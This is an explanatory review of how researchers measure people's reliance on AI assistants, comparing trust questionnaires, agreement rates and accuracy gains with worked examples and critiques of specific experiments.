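# Problems with reported trust, agreement rates and accuracy gains as measures of reliance on AI assistants

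## What it means to rely on an AI assistant

People rely on an AI assistant when they base their answers or actions on its advice. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study this because the person usually makes the final decision and the assistant is sometimes wrong. A radiologist may look at a program's reading of a scan before signing off on her own. A programmer accepts or deletes suggested code. Someone with a rash describes it to a chatbot and then decides whether to see a doctor. People in these situations can err by accepting the assistant's mistakes or by dismissing advice that would have helped.

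Researchers often measure how much people rely on an AI assistant by how much they say they trust it, how often their answers match its answers, or how much more accurate they become with its help. All three measures are fairly easy to collect, but none is the same thing as reliance.

In the strict sense, a person relies on advice when they would have answered or acted differently without it. Suppose a quiz asks whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. The assistant suggests Canberra, and the person submits Canberra. She may have known that already, or she may have been about to pick Sydney. The submitted answer is the same in both cases, but she relied on the assistant only if she was about to pick Sydney. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to know what she would have answered without the advice, and nobody can observe that once she has seen it.

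Researchers commonly count how often people accept an AI system's output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) objects that this count includes both people who deferred to the system and people who happened to think the same. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu et al., 2024) instead defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from her own. It leaves reliance undefined when the two are the same.

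*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses "reliance" more broadly, for any adhering to or overriding of advice, which would include the quiz-taker who already knew about Canberra. This definition suits the experiments the paper analyses, in which people see the advice before they give any answer. But the same behaviour produces a much larger count under this definition than under the strict one, so a reader comparing two papers on "reliance" has to check which definition each one uses.

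### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is different from reliance. Most researchers start from the definition in Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with automated systems. *Trust in automation* defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a machine or another person.

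Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and link the two through a chain taken from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape trust in it, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and fully intend to use it, but not do so because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

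Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) describes one patient who follows a doctor's suggestion without trusting it, because there is no other option, and another who trusts the suggestion but cannot afford the treatment. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

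Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance. Vereschak and colleagues surveyed 83 papers with experiments on trust in AI and found that only 22 defined trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people who received feedback learned to "trust" helpful chatbots more than unhelpful ones, 67% against 21% of the time. Those percentages describe how often people switched to the chatbot's position. Jones and colleagues asked separately how people felt about the chatbot, in a survey at the end.

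Good reliance, usually called appropriate reliance, means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the advice is wrong. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Lee and See describe harm from both, under the older names "misuse" and "disuse". The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

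The definition depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, which people could not know when they decided. By this standard, someone who follows wrong advice from an assistant that is rarely wrong has over-relied, even if following it was the sensible choice. Guo and colleagues object to the definition partly for this reason. They instead use as their standard how often an ideally rational decision-maker would follow the AI.

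"Following" advice is ambiguous in the same way. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of recent experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) go through every combination of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers. In one combination, a person is wrong at first, receives the same wrong answer as advice, and stays wrong. Under what they call the traditional view, she over-relied. Under a newer view, from 2023, her case is excluded because the advice matched her first answer. Only the newer view fits the idea that reliance is a difference the advice makes.

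### Two experimental designs

Researchers can't observe a person's unaided answer once that person has seen the advice, so they have to record it beforehand or do without it. In an answer-first design, also called sequential, people answer a question, see the advice, then answer again. In an advice-first design, also called concurrent, people see the advice before answering, and they answer once.

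Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rate their confidence in each answer before receiving any advice. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered each question again after discussing it. In most of the experiments the adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for one of the two options. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reanalyses a larger dataset with the same structure, in which 643 online workers answered a multiple-choice question unassisted and stated their confidence, then saw a chatbot's response and gave a final answer.

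With such pairs of answers, a researcher can see for each question whether a person changed their answer, in which direction, and whether the change helped. The first answer is still an imperfect guide to what the person would have finally answered without advice, because some people would change their minds on a second look anyway. Schoeffer and colleagues mention two further drawbacks. People may anchor on their first guess because they have already committed to it. And outside the laboratory, people often consult an AI system before settling on an answer of their own, so the design may represent a situation that few users are ever in.

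Showing participants the assistant's advice before they answer is closer to ordinary use, but it yields only their final answers. A comparison group that works without the assistant can show how much the advice changes answers on average, but not which answers it changed.

It is hard to establish whether people treat advice differently simply because they see it after giving their own answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the AI's verdict next to the photographs. For another 40 pairs, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. Kokje and colleagues report that people followed the advice less often when it came after a first answer that it contradicted.

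However, the two blocks count following differently. In the advice-first block, the AI's verdict appears beside every pair, so people count as following it even when they would have given the same answer anyway, which is often the case. In the answer-first block, the verdict appears only after it contradicts the person's answer, so these matches are left out. People's unaided answers in that block matched the AI on 89.38% of the pairs it got right and 25.58% of those it got wrong. Once Kokje and colleagues took these matches into account, agreement with the AI was higher in the answer-first block than in the advice-first one. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. The experiment therefore gives only weak grounds for thinking that answering first makes people resist advice.

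### A worked example

Suppose a person faces 100 questions with two options each. Alone, she gets 60 right, so her unaided accuracy, *h*, is 0.60. The assistant alone gets 90 right, so its accuracy, *a*, is 0.90. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the assistant does equally well on the questions she gets right and those she gets wrong. It then correctly answers 54 of the 60 questions she gets right and 36 of the 40 she gets wrong. That leaves 6 questions that only she gets right and 4 that both get wrong.

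Each question has only two options, so when the person and the assistant are both wrong, they give the same answer. They therefore agree from the start on 58 questions (54 + 4) and disagree on 42 (36 + 6).

She then sees the assistant's advice and keeps her answer wherever the two match. She switches to the assistant's answer on 27 of the 36 questions where only it is right, and on 3 of the 6 where only she is right.

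| Before the advice | Questions | She switches on | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Only the assistant right | 36 | 27 | 27 |
| Only the person right | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither right | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 84 |

She ends with 84 right answers. The advice changed 30 of her 100 answers, 27 from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong, and those 30 are her reliance in the strict sense. She under-relied on the advice in the 9 questions where she rejected it although it was correct, and over-relied on it in the 3 where she gave up a correct answer.

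People and AI assistants tend to make errors on the same cases, though assuming their errors are independent keeps the arithmetic simple. In the face-matching experiment, where people also chose between two options, their unaided answers were right on 89.38% of the pairs that the AI got right but only 74.42% of those it got wrong.

Of the three common measures, reported trust is whatever she says about the assistant on a questionnaire. It can't be worked out from the table. The agreement rate is the share of her final answers that match the assistant's, here 88%, because she already agreed with it on 58 questions and switched to its answer on 30 more. The accuracy gain is her accuracy with the assistant minus her unaided accuracy, here 84% − 60%, or 24 percentage points. A researcher who had used the advice-first design would know that 84 answers were right and 88 matched the assistant's,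 but could not tell which 30 the advice decided.

### How often researchers use these measures

Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 studies, most published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen of the 22 reported the accuracy of final decisions, but only about five measured how the AI changed accuracy compared with no advice. Eight reported an agreement rate. Another eight reported the switch rate, which is how often people changed their first answer after seeing the advice.

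Twenty of the 22 studies used questionnaires to collect some subjective rating, but not all of these were ratings of trust. Eight studies asked people how confident they were in their own decisions, five used a scale of trust in automation, and four asked about perceived trust in some other form.

In the review by Raees and Papangelis, twenty studies used the answer-first design and four used the advice-first design, with some papers using both. In the older survey by Vereschak and colleagues, 46 papers showed the advice first and 14 asked for an answer first. Habits may have changed since then, but the two reviews also selected different papers. Vereschak and colleagues looked for experiments on trust, which don't need a first answer, whereas Raees and Papangelis looked for experiments on appropriate reliance, where several of the measures require one.

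Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured reliance only through accuracy, agreement or switching, without assessing whether it was appropriate. The remaining 22 studies all went beyond these common measures, so the other counts cannot show how many researchers use them alone.

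## What trust questionnaires measure and how well they predict behaviour

Reported trust is the easiest of the three measures to collect. Researchers add a page of questions to an experiment, without needing to record participants' first answers or know which advice was right. Whether researchers can learn anything about reliance from the ratings depends on what the questions cover and how closely people's answers correlate with their behaviour.

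### What the questionnaires ask

Most trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with a list of statements. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used a typical set of ten after people had checked news claims with the help of an AI system. Two statements concern the system's competence, two its honesty (such as "I would characterise the AI system as honest") and two the intentions behind its development. The other four concern willingness to depend on it, for instance "I can always rely on the AI system to find information about claims". People answer each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers reverse the scores of two negatively worded statements and add up all ten, so the total runs from 10 to 50, and someone neutral about every statement scores 30. The group averages in this experiment were between 32 and 34.

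People with quite different opinions of an AI system can get the same total score on a trust questionnaire. Someone who thinks the system is competent but wouldn't act on its advice may score the same as someone who distrusts its makers but uses it anyway.

The Trust in Automation Scale, also known as the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, dates from 2000 and has twelve statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Some are about distrust, such as whether the system is deceptive. A different questionnaire with almost the same name covers six topics, including how predictable the system seems and how inclined the person is to trust automation in general. Other researchers ask a single question. Results reported as "trust" in two experiments can therefore be answers to rather different questions.

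The Trust in Automation Scale has twelve statements, which is a lot to answer in the middle of a task, so there is also a short form with three. The short form's validation tested whether scores respond to how trustworthy a system is and whether they predict people's intention to rely on it, which is also self-reported. It did not test whether scores predict reliance itself, the step after intention in Lee and See's chain from beliefs to trust to intention to reliance.

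### Why trust and reliance come apart

People deciding whether to take advice compare the assistant with the alternatives, most obviously their own answer, but a trust questionnaire covers only the assistant. Suppose the woman in the worked example thinks the assistant is right 75% of the time, and switches to its answer whenever she is less than 75% sure of her own. If she is less than 75% sure on 30 of the 42 questions where they disagree, she switches 30 times.

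A man might give the same first answers as she did and have the same opinion of the assistant, but be more confident in his own answers. He is less than 75% sure on only 10 of the 42 questions where he and the assistant disagree, so he switches to its answer 10 times. The two of them could fill in a trust questionnaire identically, even though his final answers match the assistant's on 68 questions and hers match on 88.

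In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found that people doing a warehouse-management task used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower. Making the task harder didn't change how much they used it, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In a second experiment, people had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and automation use differed between the easiest level and the hardest. In a third, which also used ships, automation use depended on how demanding people felt the task to be and on changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence. Jones and colleagues found in all four of their experiments that the surer people were of a first answer, the less often an adviser persuaded them to change it.

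Circumstances also affect whether people check advice. They may accept advice they would normally check when they are short of time, or check advice they mostly trust when a mistake would be serious. The effort of checking also matters. Warren and colleagues put the evidence behind each AI verdict one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim. In earlier experiments by other researchers, which linked to evidence on outside pages, only 10 to 28% of people clicked.

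Checking was associated with less use of the AI. People accepted the AI's verdict 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% when they did not, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the experimenters. People chose whether to look at the evidence, so they may have looked because they already doubted the verdict.

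Relying on an assistant may also increase people's trust in it. Patton cites a 1989 suggestion that people want to trust the things they depend on. If that is right, people who have followed an assistant for an hour will rate it more highly partly because they followed it, and a correlation between trust and reliance can't be used to determine which came first.

### Do more trusting people rely more?

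"Trust predicts reliance" can mean that more trusting people rely more than less trusting people, that one person relies more when her trust is high, or that people rely more on systems they trust more. These claims often get merged, but one can hold without the others. For example, if an office replaced a poor assistant with a good one, everyone might come to trust the new one more and use it more, but the most trusting people might still use it no more than their colleagues.

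People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research that correlates trust with dependence, a behavioural measure of how far people use automation or act on its recommendations. The average correlation across people was quite low.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave them advice that was correct for 11 of the students. Half the participants worked in an advice-first design and half in an answer-first one. They weren't told the correct answers during the task. At the end, all of them filled in a version of the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire.

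Trust scores correlated at 0.25 with how often people's final answers matched the AI's. Among people who had given a first answer, trust also correlated at 0.25 with how often they switched when the AI disagreed. Both measures of reliance have flaws. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one. At 0.25, differences in trust account for about 6% of the variation in each measure.

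The link between trust scores and switch rates may be stronger than the measured correlation of 0.25, because random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. Judging by the averages, a participant in the answer-first group had only about six disagreements with the AI, too few to give more than a rough estimate of their switch rate. If, for example, noise made up half the variation in switch rates and a tenth of the variation in trust scores, the correlation without noise would be 0.25 / √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.37. Even then, most of the differences in reliance would have other causes.

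Trust and behaviour responded to different things in this experiment. Participants who felt they knew the subject reported more trust in the AI but did not follow it more. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction accepted its wrong predictions more often. Questionnaires alone would not have revealed this increase in over-reliance, because the order of answering had no general effect on reported trust. Explanations raised trust among people who answered first and slightly lowered it among people who saw the prediction at once, but reliance showed no corresponding pattern.

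*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, found no link between trust and use. In it, 17 military aviators flew four simulated sessions while handling four subtasks at once. They could hand any subtask to automation that worked either 70% or 90% of the time. They reported their general inclination to trust technology and, after each session, filled in the twelve-statement checklist about the automation they had just used. The researchers recorded how long the automation was running, how often the aviators turned it on unprompted, and how often they did so when prompted.

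Aviators who were generally more inclined to trust technology also trusted this automation more. Neither kind of trust predicted any of the three behaviours. Task and workload did predict behaviour, as aviators handed over the tracking and resource-management subtasks more readily than the other subtasks and were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link. A correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and if the true value were 0.25, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in six. The result is therefore consistent with the weak correlation that Spillner and colleagues found, but it makes a strong one unlikely. Handing a subtask to a machine also differs from taking advice on a question, since the aviators gained time as well as accuracy.

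### Does a person rely more when her trust rises?

Trust ratings are hard to compare between people because one person's 5 out of 7 may be another person's 3. Asking the same person repeatedly avoids this problem and lets researchers record trust before the behaviour it should predict.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust in an AI after each of 30 consecutive problems. People answered each problem, saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Two groups of 30 people answered school science questions, one with an AI whose confidence figures were accurate and the other with an overconfident AI. A third group, made up of 20 doctors, diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

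When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer more often the more trust they had just reported. The correlation between trust and the switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across groups. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

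These correlations are far higher than 0.25, but they were calculated differently. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the disagreements of everyone in a group, sorted them by trust rating, and correlated the ratings with the average switch rate at each rating. Averaging removes most of the variation in what people do, so the averages can correlate almost perfectly with trust even when individual decisions correlate with it only weakly. For example, if people switch in 30% of disagreements when their trust is 0, and 4 percentage points more often for each extra point of trust, they switch in 70% when it is 10. The eleven averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. The correlation for individual decisions, scored 1 for a switch and 0 for a refusal, also depends on how much trust varies. If trust ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, people switch half the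 time, so the decisions have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their correlation with trust is 0.04 × 2.5 / 0.5, or 0.2.

Pooling decisions across participants also mixes differences between people with changes within each person. One participant might report a trust of 3 throughout and rarely switch, while another reports 8 throughout and switches often. Together they would produce a positive correlation, although neither one's trust changed. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that people with generally low trust supply more of the low-trust decisions. Testing whether a person relies more when her own trust rises would require comparing her high-trust decisions with her low-trust ones.

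The feedback is a third complication, because people learned after each problem whether the AI had been right. Seeing it fail could lower both the next rating and the willingness to switch, in which case the rating would predict behaviour without causing it.

Reported trust seems useful as a sign of when the AI should intervene. In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason used the ratings to decide when the AI should add an explanation. When a person's trust was 4 or lower, the AI gave an explanation supporting its answer, and people wrongly rejected its advice 13 to 31% less than they did at low-trust moments without explanations. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong, and over-reliance fell by 10 to 23%. Giving the same explanations all the time worked less well and in some settings did harm.

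Explanations timed by the ratings worked better than constant ones, which suggests that the ratings carry some information about what people are about to do. The difference could also arise because people pay more attention to explanations when they see fewer of them. None of the experiments included a group that received explanations as often as the timed group but at random moments. Such a group would have shown whether the timing mattered.

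Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate people's trust from the record of their interactions rather than by asking them, but no method they tried reliably identified when trust was high or low. Asking may reveal something that doesn't show in behaviour, or the ratings may be partly noise, which no method could have predicted. Srinivasan and Thomason's success in timing the explanations slightly favours the first possibility.

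The aviators also rated their trust several times, but their ratings did not predict their use of the automation. However, their trust had little opportunity to change over four sessions, and they rated it only after each session ended.

### Do people rely more on assistants that they trust more?

The case for questionnaires is better in experiments where researchers changed how reliable the automation was, which Patton and Wickens looked at separately. People gave more reliable automation higher trust ratings and used it more, but trust rose twice as fast as use. A company that improves its assistant and then surveys its users should therefore see trust ratings rise. If it treats the size of that rise as the increase in reliance, it will probably overestimate.

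The experiments by Jones and colleagues show both the agreement and its limits. In the first, 123 psychology students each discussed four questions with a language model. The researchers fixed in advance whether the model argued for the right answer on all four questions, on two, or on none. It argued for the student's answer on two questions and against it on the other two. After each conversation the student learned the correct answer. On a fifth and final question, the model always argued against the student's first answer and had about a one in two chance of being right, whatever its earlier record. The students then rated the model from 1 to 7 on several scales, including how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. A second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that the students were not told the correct answers.

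| Feedback | Accuracy on the first four questions | Average rating, 1 to 7 | Followed on the final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100% | 4.1 | 95% |
| Yes | 50% | 3.9 | 80% |
| Yes | 0% | 2.5 | 61% |
| No | 100% | 4.5 | 90% |
| No | 50% | 3.9 | 88% |
| No | 0% | 3.9 | 89% |

The students in the third row had seen the model be wrong all four times and gave it low ratings, yet 61% of them let it change their answer on the final question.

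The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the question each student was least sure about as the final one. Average confidence was 21% on the final questions and 91% on the first four. Someone who is close to guessing may change her answer without any advice. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in her first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected rate of chance switching therefore ranges from zero for a person who is certain to half for a person who has no idea. The baseline averaged 40%, but it is an assumption about guessing, since nobody asked students the question again without a conversation in between. If it is roughly right, the model with the terrible record raised switching about 21 percentage points above chance, which is statistically clear but much less than 61.

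Students acted more in line with their ratings when they were confident. On the fourth question, where confidence was high, only 35% of the students whom the always-wrong model contradicted switched to its answer. The rating scale refers to "a real situation" in general, but people's behaviour depended heavily on the specific situation.

Without feedback, the students followed all three models about equally often on the final question, even though they had noticed some difference between them. When asked how often the model had given incorrect information, they rated the always-right model 3.0 out of 7 and the other two 4.0, a statistically significant difference. Their ratings of how likely they were to follow the model's advice did not differ significantly.

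Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may have been slightly aware that the model was unreliable, but not enough to change their behaviour. They also suggest that the ratings may reflect earlier reliance. On the first four questions, where students often knew enough to resist a false argument, they had sided with the always-right model in 83% of disagreements and with the always-wrong one in 53%. A student who had rejected the model's arguments twice might well conclude that it made mistakes.

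Across the six groups in the table, trust ratings and how often students followed the assistant correlate at about 0.92. This is as high as the figures from Srinivasan and Thomason, and averaging inflates it just as much. The correlation falls to about 0.40 without the group that received feedback on the always-wrong model. Ratings distinguished an assistant that students had learned was wrong from the rest, but were of little use for ranking the others.

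The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and used a harder test. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Ratings and behaviour agreed in these comparisons. With feedback, students rated the assistant with the perfect record as more reliable than the one that was always wrong, and followed its advice more. Without feedback, neither the ratings nor how much students followed the advice differed significantly between the two assistants.

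Some students got a one-line hint labelled as coming from an AI assistant instead of a conversation. Students judged the conversational assistant more likely than the hint to be making errors, but they followed it on 42% of final questions, compared with 17% for the hint. They also found it more persuasive and more likeable. Whether the questionnaire agrees with behaviour therefore depends on which questions the researcher counts as measuring trust.

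In the fourth experiment the adviser was either a newer language model or another participant, and everyone received feedback. People followed the language model on 90% of final questions if its record was perfect and on 55% if it had been right half the time, and they rated its reliability higher in the first case. They followed human advisers only slightly more often after a perfect record (51% against 45%) and rated them no more reliable, even though they recognised that these advisers had made fewer mistakes. The reliability ratings therefore matched how often people followed the advice, and not only the errors they had noticed.

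Jones and colleagues conclude that self-reports broadly mirrored reliance, and the evidence mostly supports this for comparisons between kinds of adviser. These comparisons do not establish whether, among people with the same adviser, those who rated it higher followed it more. Students also gave their ratings after making all their decisions. By then, those in the feedback groups had learned whether the final piece of advice was right and could take that into account. The ratings therefore show how well people's opinions fit their past behaviour, which is an easier test than predicting their next decision.

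### A correlation that changes sign

Warren and colleagues report seemingly contradictory correlations between trust and use of an AI system's verdicts in a fact-checking experiment. The 208 participants each saw eight claims with the system's verdict, and decided each time whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw no real explanation. Over all participants, trust and use of the verdicts correlated at +0.425. But the correlations reported for the separate groups are all negative, at −0.17 for explained verdicts, −0.35 for explained uncertainty, and −0.35 for no real explanation.

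In principle, pooled data could show a positive correlation between trust and use of the AI even if the more trusting people within each group used it less. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It would require large differences between the groups, with the groups that had higher average trust also using the AI much more.

The group averages were close together. Average trust was 33.9 in the group with explained verdicts, 33.4 with explained uncertainty and 32.0 with no explanation. People in these groups used the AI's verdict 57.8%, 51.8% and 54.2% of the time. The paper's statistical tests imply that group membership accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust and less than 2% of the variation in use. Differences between groups can therefore add at most about 0.01 to the pooled correlation (the product of the square roots of those two shares). If the three negative correlations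 were right, the pooled correlation would have to be negative too, probably near −0.3. Grouping cannot explain the reversal, so at least one of the reported figures is wrong.

The pooled correlation of 0.425 is probably sound, because Warren and colleagues also report a regression of use on trust whose slope and standard error imply the same value. The error is more likely to be in the figures for the separate groups. A lost minus sign in the analysis wouldn't be enough to explain them, because correlations of 0.17, 0.35 and 0.35 would give a pooled value near 0.3.

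A more likely explanation is that the three puzzling figures are the correlations of trust with evidence use, printed under the wrong description. Their average is −0.29, the same as the pooled correlation the paper reports between trust and how often people used the evidence. The match could be a coincidence, and only the data would show whether it is. But the paper contains at least one other slip about trust. It gives an F statistic of 0.091 with a p-value of 0.40 for the difference in trust between groups, but an F of 0.91 would yield that p-value.

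Sun's thesis reports the same positive and negative correlations as the paper but renames the paper's "trust" measure "subjective reliance", on the ground that this is essentially what the questionnaire measures. The new name has some justification, since four of the ten statements are about willingness to depend on the system. But the other six are about its competence, its honesty and the intentions behind it, and a person can agree with all six without ever using the system. The new name also makes the finding sound more obvious than it is, because a reader who learns that subjective reliance predicts reliance may not realise that subjective reliance is a questionnaire score.

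If the pooled correlation of 0.425 is right, it is the strongest correlation between individual participants' trust and behaviour in any of these experiments. It may be this high partly because the questionnaire resembled the task. Participants had spent half an hour deciding whether to use the AI's verdicts, and several of the questionnaire's statements were in effect about their willingness to do so. Even so, trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in use, and accepting a verdict is not reliance in the strict sense.

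### Does asking about trust change behaviour?

Asking about trust either before or after a decision can distort the results. Warren, Spillner and Jones, each with colleagues, asked at the end, when the answers could no longer influence the decisions under study but the decisions could influence the answers. Srinivasan and Thomason asked before each new decision, which is the right order for testing whether trust predicts behaviour, but the question may change the behaviour. A person who has just given the AI 9 out of 10 may feel inconsistent if she rejects its next answer. Or the question may remind her to think about whether the AI deserves her trust, and make her more careful.

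Their experiments can't show whether either happened, because every participant rated the AI after every problem, including those in the groups without extra explanations. Comparisons between the groups are still fairly reliable, since any effect of asking was present in all of them, but the link between ratings and switching is less reliable. If people try to act consistently with what they have just said, the question itself produced part of that link, and the link would be weaker among ordinary users, who aren't asked to rate an assistant 30 times in a row. A simple test would be to ask only a random half of the participants about their trust and compare how often the two halves switch.

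## What an agreement rate counts

An agreement rate is based on what people do, so it avoids the problems of self-reports. Researchers can calculate it without knowing people's first answers or which advice was right, so they can use it in experiments that show people the advice before they answer, and with records of a product in ordinary use.

If people keep every answer that the assistant confirms, then

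agreement rate = initial agreement + (initial disagreement × switch rate)

Initial agreement is the share of questions on which a person's unaided answer matches the assistant's, and initial disagreement is the remaining share. The woman in the worked example switches to the assistant's answer in 30 of 42 disagreements (71%), so the formula gives an agreement rate of 0.58 + (0.42 × 0.71), or 88%. Only the 30 percentage points that come from switching are reliance in the strict sense.

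When questions have two options and errors are independent, initial agreement is *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*), where *h* is her unaided accuracy and *a* is the assistant's accuracy. In the example this is 0.54 + 0.04, or 58%. Someone who knows as much as she does but ignores the assistant would therefore agree with it 58% of the time.

### Skill raises agreement

People who know more agree more often with a good assistant before they see its advice. Suppose an expert gets 90 of the 100 questions right alone. Before he sees the advice, he and the assistant agree on 82 questions, with both right on 81 and both wrong on 1. He is sceptical of the advice and switches to the assistant's answer on only 9 of the 18 questions where they disagree.

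| Person | Unaided accuracy | Initial agreement | Switch rate | Answers changed | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in the worked example | 60% | 58% | 71% | 30 | 88% |
| Same knowledge, ignores the advice | 60% | 58% | 0% | 0 | 58% |
| Sceptical expert | 90% | 82% | 50% | 9 | 91% |
| Expert who ignores the advice | 90% | 82% | 0% | 0 | 82% |

The sceptical expert has a higher agreement rate than the woman, although he switches less readily and the advice changed fewer than a third as many of his answers as hers.

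Something similar may have happened in an experiment with 249 people in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). Participants answered four-option logic questions, saw advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time, and answered again. Their final answers matched the AI's on 66.5% of questions, and they switched to the AI's answer in 45.3% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it. By the formula, their first answers must have matched the AI's on roughly 39% of questions, which is more than half of the final agreement.

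He and colleagues also compared people by how well they judged their own scores on the first six questions. Those who underestimated their scores agreed with the AI slightly more than those who judged them correctly (70% against 69%) but switched slightly less (50% against 53%). Both differences are small enough to be chance. Those who underestimated their scores also ended with more right answers. People who overestimated their scores clearly agreed less (59%) and switched less (32%), so the agreement rate gave the right impression in that comparison.

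The agreement rate also depends on the assistant's accuracy. If the expert ignores an assistant that is right 70% of the time, he agrees with it on 66% of questions. If his employer replaces it with one that is right 90% of the time, and he ignores that one too, his agreement rate rises to 82%. The employer might conclude that he has started to use the assistant.

### Shared errors, more options and common answers

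Initial agreement can vary a good deal even when both accuracies stay the same. If all 10 of the assistant's errors in the worked example fell on questions that the woman also gets wrong, they would both be right on 60 questions and both wrong on 10, so they would agree on 70 before she saw any advice. If all 10 errors fell on questions she gets right, they would agree on only 50. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, the overlap in errors made initial agreement about 2 percentage points higher than it would have been with independent errors.

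Extra options reduce initial agreement because two parties who are both wrong may choose different wrong answers. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the woman and the assistant would agree on about 55% of questions instead of 58%. The difference is small because the assistant is rarely wrong. Two parties who both guess would agree half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. But if almost everyone who errs on a four-option question picks the same wrong option, agreement is about as high as with two options.

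Agreement rises when the same answer is correct in most cases. Suppose 5 in every 100 X-rays show a fracture, and a doctor and a program each report a fracture in a random 5% of images without examining them. They agree on 90.5% of the images (0.95² + 0.05²), nearly always because both report no fracture. The formula for independent errors would give only 83%, which is too low because their errors overlap heavily, as both miss almost every real fracture.

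Statisticians adjust for the agreement expected by chance. They estimate it from how often each answer occurs, subtract it from the observed agreement, and divide the result by the largest value that difference could have had. The doctor and the program score 0 on this scale, and perfect agreement scores 1.

### High agreement, little influence

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an AI system influences people's decisions. Its influence index is the chance-adjusted agreement between people's final decisions and the AI's advice, minus the same figure for their first decisions. An index of 0 means that agreement did not rise after people saw the advice. In the worked example, chance agreement is 50% if both options are correct equally often. The woman's adjusted agreement is 0.16 before the advice and 0.76 after it, so her index is 0.60.

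The researchers applied the index to four experiments in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's output, and then gave a final diagnosis.

| Task | Clinicians | Final agreement with the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 0.00 |

Agreement was highest for endoscopy, but clinicians changed their diagnosis to match the AI's in only 7% of those cases. The two radiological tasks, X-rays and MRI scans, had almost the same agreement rate, but one had the highest index and the other the lowest. The radiologists who read the MRI scans were initially right 79% of the time, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, those accuracy rates alone would make them agree on 67% of scans.

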